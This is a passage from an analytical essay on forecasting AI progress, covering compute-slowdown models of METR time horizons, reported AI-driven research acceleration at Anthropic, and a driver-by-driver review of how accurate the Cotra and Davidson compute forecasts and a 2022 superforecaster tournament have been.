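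The equations rely on many guessed values, including the maximum efficiency of software and the amount of compute needed to automate all work. *GATE* also assumes a single planner who invests in whatever is best for consumers in the long run, which is not how competing companies decide. It is therefore better for finding which assumptions matter than for predicting dates. A further weakness for this purpose is that money alone improves software in its research equation, so a shortage of chips wouldn't directly slow research.

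### From compute growth to time horizons

Other models make compute the main input to research. METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They made four assumptions:

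- The time horizon depends only on effective training compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is now training compute.
- Progress in algorithms depends on the compute used for experiments, E, according to dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.
- Training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute.
- The time horizon and research compute have both grown at constant rates.

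Dividing the equation for algorithms by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. For that rate to stay constant, the two terms must cancel each other's growth, so β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. Algorithms therefore improve λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows, where growth rates are logarithms of annual growth factors. It follows that

growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

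Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. If the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, ε must have been constant too, and growth in the horizon is then proportional to growth in compute. If growth in research compute slowed from 4× a year to 2×, which is half as fast on a log scale, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7.

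To check whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained 95% of the variation within each group of models, after they corrected for the unusually large amounts of training data used for small models. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line seems to flatten at the top.

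The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. This four-year delay becomes seven years if a model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows. If ε falls as compute rises, the delays grow, to seven years instead of two for a one-week horizon.

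Adding human researchers makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The model rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research never lacks labour, whether human or AI, so more or better AI researchers can't speed it up. They call this assumption contestable and say the model is accurate only until such an acceleration begins.

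### Progress that sped up without compute

Apart from that question, the assumption of constant growth looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, and that growth in Epoch's own capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours. At that pace, models would reach a horizon of one month, or about 167 working hours, in the autumn of 2027. This is well before 2029, when Whitfill and colleagues expected models to reach it if compute growth didn't slow, though the dates aren't strictly comparable because the newer tasks are harder.

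The earlier part of the acceleration may be due to a change in methods, as developers began to use more trial-and-error training and to let models compute for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, though a fourth showed no acceleration.

Anthropic's acceleration is a more direct test. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3× and 3× were both plausible. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities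 index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration hadn't come from faster growth in training compute. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

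METR's statement covers only training compute, so Whitfill and colleagues' model could still hold if compute for experiments had started growing much faster, but that is unlikely. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4× a year since 2023 and stayed close to that trend in 2026. If capability growth is proportional to compute growth, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would require compute to grow about 14× a year (4 to the power 1.9). To make up the difference, Anthropic would have had to move a very large share of its chips to experiments.

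The evidence has serious gaps, however. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger.

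AI did not cause every jump in capability. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than AI assistance. This can be consistent with METR's 80% figure, which is for October 2026 and includes later models. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time.

The effect was larger than some forecasters expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026. AI's help at Anthropic is still far from a software-only singularity, because human researchers direct the work, mostly using AI as an assistant, and Anthropic's compute has kept growing quickly. But the findings are strong evidence against the assumption that extra research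 labour can't speed up progress.

### Why a bound on compute doesn't bound capability

An acceleration of this size implies much faster growth in effective compute. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and better algorithms multiply that by 3, so effective compute grows 15× a year. Epoch AI's capabilities index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so an index growing 1.9 times as fast implies that effective compute grows about 170× a year (15 to the power 1.9). If training compute still grows 5×, algorithms have to supply the other 34×. At the two ends of METR's interval, they would have to supply 12× and 390×.

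In the high case of the earlier four-year projection, ceilings on cluster cost and run length limited growth in training compute to 440-fold. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year would turn that into a 36,000-fold increase in effective compute, and progress of 34× a year, Anthropic's recent pace, would make it 590-million-fold. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's pace could last four years, and the bound on training compute can't be used to judge which rate is more realistic because it is the same for both.

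A developer can also get more out of a trained model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *GATE* treats 100 times as much compute per answer as equivalent to between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. The gain is limited to a few orders of magnitude, but a forecast that sets an upper bound only on training compute omits it.

A cap on compute would also slow progress in algorithms. However many AI researchers a company has, they have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips.

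How much it would slow them depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. In the version of their model that includes staff, Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI that give labour a weight of 0.67 and compute a weight of 0.33, with λ/β at 0.95:

growth of A = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of compute + 0.67 × growth of labour)

They apply this to human staff. Suppose instead that AI did all the research labour. More chips could run more AI researchers, and better algorithms would get more work out of each chip, so labour would grow as fast as compute and A together. Solving the equation then gives

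growth of A = 2.6 × growth of compute

With compute growing 3× a year, algorithms would improve about 18× a year, compared with 2.8× when compute is the only input. The time horizon would grow about 1.85 times as fast with the same chips. Progress would still depend on compute growth, because algorithms could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if labour's weight times λ/β exceeded 1, and here it is 0.64. The estimates behind that number are rough, though, and the product would exceed 1 if λ/β were only a little above 1.5.

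Labour may be a poorer substitute for experiments than this formula allows. Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case where coding gets faster but the other steps in a project cannot be sped up. If coding takes half of the project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. The same arithmetic applies to time spent waiting for experiments. It may help explain how Anthropic's staff could report being about 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubled.

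METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no evidence of one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. The possible limits it considered included compute for experiments, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. METR wasn't confident in this finding, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if compute were tightly capped.

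Even if experiments are a severe bottleneck, a cap on compute only slows progress in algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, if compute stops growing, the growth rate of A falls towards zero, but A keeps rising without limit. *GATE* does have a limit, because its users must enter a maximum for software efficiency. An upper bound on capability needs an assumed limit on software efficiency as well as a bound on compute.

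## How accurate decomposition forecasts have been

Few decomposition forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened. The most influential are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it. Cotra and Davidson both underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, mostly because algorithms improved faster than they expected.

### Cotra and Davidson, driver by driver

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, then projected when somebody could afford that much. Davidson kept this structure and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research on chips and software. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, a gain of about 1.6× a year. At the 3× a year that later studies found, one FLOP with 2025 software would be worth 243 with 2020 software.

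In 2025 John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander reports the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 1.3 | 23% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 2.3 | 77% |
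| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 3.0 | 100% |

(The 2.8× is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithms.)

Errors in growth factors multiply, so logarithms can split the total error among drivers, as they do growth. Algorithms account for ln(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ ln(10.7 ÷ 3.6), or 0.84 ÷ 1.09, which is about 77% of the error. Alexander judges that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute but ignored the length of training runs. Runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year, which is enough to explain the rest of the error.

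Effective compute grew about three times as fast as forecast each year, which compounds to a 230-fold gap after five years.

The forecast of 3.6× may be a mistake, however, because Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute. Crox put growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5× a year, and Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.4× (1.41 for spending, 1.32 for price-performance and 1.3 for algorithms). If the forecast was 2.5×, algorithms are still the largest source of error, at just under 60%, but physical compute becomes a serious one too, and the five-year gap is about 1,400-fold.

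### Where the algorithmic estimate came from

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress had received the least research time of the draft's four main components. The estimate relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't yet test whether a change reduces the compute needed to train transformative AI.

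On a log scale, that adjustment caused about 30% of the error in the algorithmic forecast, and the rest was already in the source. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

The "measured" value of 3.0×, which comes from data on pretraining between 2012 and 2023, is also uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It finds that the compute needed to match an existing model's capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year. One reader objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods,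 so later models that matched them look very efficient. That seems a good reason to doubt the 60×, but the forecast of 1.3× still looks too low, because it is below every central estimate published since.

Cotra's model also capped the total gain from algorithms, so correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress wouldn't have fixed the model for long. For two of Cotra's methods of estimating the compute requirement, the cap was a factor of 1,000 over the whole century. Algorithms improving at 3× a year would reach it in 6.3 years.

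### The largest training run of 2025

Besides growth rates, Cotra forecast that the most expensive training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ FLOP. Together, these imply a training run of 4×10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

This is much closer than Epoch AI's 2022 extrapolation of total training compute, whose range for 2025 ended at 1.4×10²⁶ FLOP. In this case, two rough guesses about drivers gave a more accurate forecast than a trend fitted to total compute, even though the trend used two more years of data.

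Cotra's forecast was accurate partly by luck, because its two errors offset each other. At the $2 per chip-hour used earlier, Grok 4 cost about $700 million, so the spending forecast was 1.4 times too high. But each dollar bought about 7×10¹⁷ FLOP, 1.8 times what Cotra expected.

In 2022 Cotra raised the estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8×10¹⁸. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the reasons: new chips were two to three times as powerful as Cotra had assumed, big companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about a half. Each correction was sensible, but making them while keeping spending at $1 billion would have turned an accurate forecast into one of 3.8×10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times too high. Cotra also became more doubtful that anybody would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

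### Did the structure hold?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thinks that Cotra's method worked but one bad input made the answer wrong. Part of his evidence is Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, which moved the date when AI could do all economically valuable tasks from about 2040 to about 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect.

Crox's recalculation, though, changed the growth rates and also lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2×10³² FLOP.

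| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

(Crox's figure of about 2030 is an average over several scenarios.)

The lower requirement moved the date further than the faster growth did, but much less evidence supports it. Crox guessed that the best models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and acknowledges that this figure is hard to ground in data. Crox then calculated the new requirement from that guess and the assumption in Davidson's model that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute.

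This supports the critics who replied to Alexander that the requirement was always the hard part. Cotra had estimated it from several biological "anchors". With 2020 methods, the median was about 10²⁸ FLOP for the anchor based on how much a human brain computes as a person grows up, and about 10⁴¹ for the one based on all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Even at 10.7× a year, effective compute would take more than 12 years to grow by the 13 orders of magnitude between them.

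Alexander answers that the extremes cancel out, so removing every anchor except the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, hardly changes the model's result. The evolution anchor consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, and the critics ask why anyone should trust the middle of a range when the same method produced its ends. I think the critics have the stronger argument. If high and low guesses cancel, that shows only that the forecaster spread them evenly around the middle one.

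There is some evidence about the lowest anchor, the childhood anchor, but the higher anchors remain untested. If algorithms improved 3× a year from 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the childhood anchor's median, but Grok 4 did not have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

A model with this many adjustable inputs can also produce almost any date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of AI 2027, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet in the early 2020s, changing the values that looked wrong to him, and getting a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the approach, took this as a sign that people start from an intuition and then look for parameters that match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed the intuitions. Both could be right, since working through a spreadsheet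 can help someone think without giving outsiders much reason to believe the output.

Other methods did no better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, compares several. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 by early 2026. A survey of AI researchers gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later. Cotra's 2050 was earlier than both initial dates, and so closer to the later ones. The definitions differ, and being closer to current opinion doesn't make a forecast accurate, because nobody can score any of these dates yet.

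### Fixed values and missing drivers

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concluded that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave the compute requirement a probability distribution but used single numbers for the halving times of compute prices and algorithms. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data.

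Suppose the forecaster had kept 1.3× a year as the median rate of algorithmic progress but allowed a 10% chance of at least 3×. After ten years, there would be a 10% chance of having at least 4,300 times as much effective compute as in the median case. If effective compute grows 3.6× a year in the median case, a milestone ten years away would arrive in about six years if algorithms improved 3× a year instead. A model with a fixed 1.3× leaves out this possibility. In Cotra's model, dates as early as today's typical forecast had less than a 10% chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

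Cotra let readers change the inputs, which is an informal kind of sensitivity analysis, but it relies on the reader to know which input is doubtful and how far to move it. A distribution for each driver would have shown that algorithms mattered a great deal. The blogger nostalgebraist noted at the time, in an aside to an argument about Moore's law, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

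Distributions wouldn't have helped with drivers the forecasting model lacked, such as the length of training runs and the compute an AI model uses while answering. The second became important in 2024 with the first reasoning models. Alexander thinks the shift to using more compute while answering was too small to explain the error. A critic replied that it was the kind of shift Yudkowsky had warned about, and pointed out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. Another reader answered that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

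This disagreement is partly about how to classify reasoning. If a forecaster counts it as algorithmic progress, as MIRI does by including post-training in its figures, no driver is missing but the algorithmic forecast looks worse. If the forecaster adds a separate driver for it, the old algorithmic forecast looks better but the old list of drivers is incomplete.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

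In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks, and some of the questions covered the same drivers. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of these 80, 31 or 32 answered each question about the drivers. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' medians into inputs for Cotra's model.

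| | Cotra | Superforecasters | Measured since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | about $700 million (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Growth in that cost | 1.3–1.4× a year | 1.09× | 3.5× |
| Growth in price-performance | 1.32× | 1.18× | 1.3–1.5× |
| Algorithmic gain | 1.2–1.4× | 1.5× | about 3× |

(The forecast growth rates are long-run averages, to 2100 for Cotra and mostly to 2050 for the superforecasters, so a few fast years don't refute them. The superforecasters' algorithmic figure is for image classification up to 2030.)

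The spending forecast was the first to fail, because by July 2023 a developer had already spent more on a single training run than the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. An estimate extrapolated back from the cost of Grok 4, assuming spending grew 3.5× a year, is roughly $370 million for the end of 2024, ten times the median forecast.

The long-run forecast was even less accurate. At 1.09× growth a year, $35 million becomes only about $300 million in 2050, but Grok 4 cost more than twice that in 2025. Spending shows little sign of slowing to that rate.

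The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Many superforecasters estimated the cost of the largest training run at the time and applied a modest multiplier. Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a system that could transform the economy, and worked backwards. A modest multiplier didn't account for costs that were growing several-fold a year, although starting from the recent past is usually good practice in forecasting.

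Crox's update, which used newer data, was also too low on spending. In February 2025 Crox expected the best models of 2027 to train in data centres costing about $10 billion. Three months later, Epoch AI priced a cluster due in mid-2026 at about $17 billion.

Hadshar found that Cotra's 2022 estimate and the superforecasters' forecast of price-performance were both too low by 2023. Cotra's was closer, and the measured value lay outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. The tournament question covered retail prices and left out improvements specific to machine learning, so part of the difference comes from its wording.

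The definition of FLOP per dollar can determine whether a forecast looks accurate. An H100 that costs $30,000 and runs at its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for four years performs about 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's revised 3.8×10¹⁸. The same chip rented for $2 an hour at 40% utilisation performs about 7×10¹⁷, which equals the superforecasters' median for 2024. Both methods are valid, so a forecaster who doesn't specify one in advance can claim success with either number.

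The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra on only one driver, algorithms. They were closer to the outcome, though for a narrower task. Their forecast of faster algorithmic progress made little difference in Cotra's model, where the slow growth they forecast in spending and price-performance moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 35% chance that enough compute for transformative AI would be available by 2070, but when asked directly, they put the chance of transformative AI by then at 3.75%. Hadshar thinks they would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. Their spending forecast has been so wrong that the 3.75% deserves less weight than their general record would suggest, at least to the extent that it depended on how much they expected developers to spend.

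### Epoch AI's back-test of model counts

To test its projection of how many models will pass a compute threshold, Epoch AI fitted a trend to models published up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. It then repeated the test with data up to 2019.

| Data up to | Years ahead | Average error in the 2024 count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 5 models |
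| 2019 | 5 | 8.5 models |

The five-year result is fairly impressive, because the data ended before GPT-3. But an error of five models is hard to judge without the counts, since it would be much worse if six models passed the threshold than if 40 did. Both tests also predict the same year, so one unusual year would affect both. Epoch AI's count for 2024 was probably incomplete, since some models enter its database only after other researchers have cited them often enough.

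More importantly, the back-test didn't test the decomposition. It extrapolated the average trend in training compute directly, whereas Epoch AI's actual projection estimates the size of the largest training run from separate drivers. The test therefore supports the view that compute trends were steady between 2019 and 2024, but it doesn't show whether Epoch AI can forecast investment.

A proper test would compare the projection itself with later counts. Epoch AI's median projection was 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 to 80 across its scenarios. The start of 2027 is only weeks away, but a count from Epoch AI's database may not show whether the projection was accurate. The projection covers only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate, which in 2023 was 44 of the 70 notable models in the database. If developers disclose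 less, the count will fall short of the projection even if they train as many large models as Epoch AI expected.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Disclosure has become much worse. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI capabilities from public data but ended up auditing the data. The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa chose them for their importance or because the forecast needed them, so the list is incomplete.

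| | Closed systems (27) | Open-weight systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

Outsiders rarely know both how much compute went into a system and how long a task it can complete. They know the compute for the open systems and the task length for the closed ones. None of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample has a compute estimate.

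If all models above 10²⁶ FLOP were closed, and the same share of them had compute estimates, a database would show about nine models when there were actually 30. Someone checking Epoch AI's projection against that count could then conclude that an accurate forecast was more than three times too high.

Costa notes that disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open, so analysts can't safely treat the known systems as typical of the rest. The developers with the most compute now have the strongest commercial reasons to keep it secret. Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest training run with a well-known compute estimate. If the trend is 5× a year, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 5×10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders have little way to check whether one did.

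Missing compute data affects estimates of algorithmic progress most, because forecasters infer it from how much better models perform than their training compute would predict. This makes algorithmic progress, the driver that caused the largest past error, one of the hardest to score now. For example, if a new model matches one from a year earlier and seems to have used a third of the compute, the implied gain is 3× a year. If the estimate of its compute could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the gain could be anything from 1× to 9×. Comparing models released five years apart would narrow the range to between 2.4× and 3.7× a year, but a five-year average is a poor guide to the current pace.

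Costa also found problems with the measures of capability. METR revised its set of tasks in 2026, and seven systems have results from both versions. For these systems, a doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones. A time horizon that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would therefore double about every six months on the new ones, with no change in the models. The revision could explain some of the recent acceleration in time horizons, but its effect is far too small to explain a fall in the doubling time to 3.6 months.

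Seven systems are too few to be confident about the correction, and its 95% interval runs from almost no change to an effect nearly twice as large. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion between two versions of a test would require roughly 23 to 31 systems that had taken both. METR's programme supplies 73% of the measurements in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of the evidence.

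Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model or looked for flaws in it, and they recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies do both. These institutions could use public information to check the arithmetic and the sensitivity to each input, but they would need the developers' own figures to score the forecasts of training compute.
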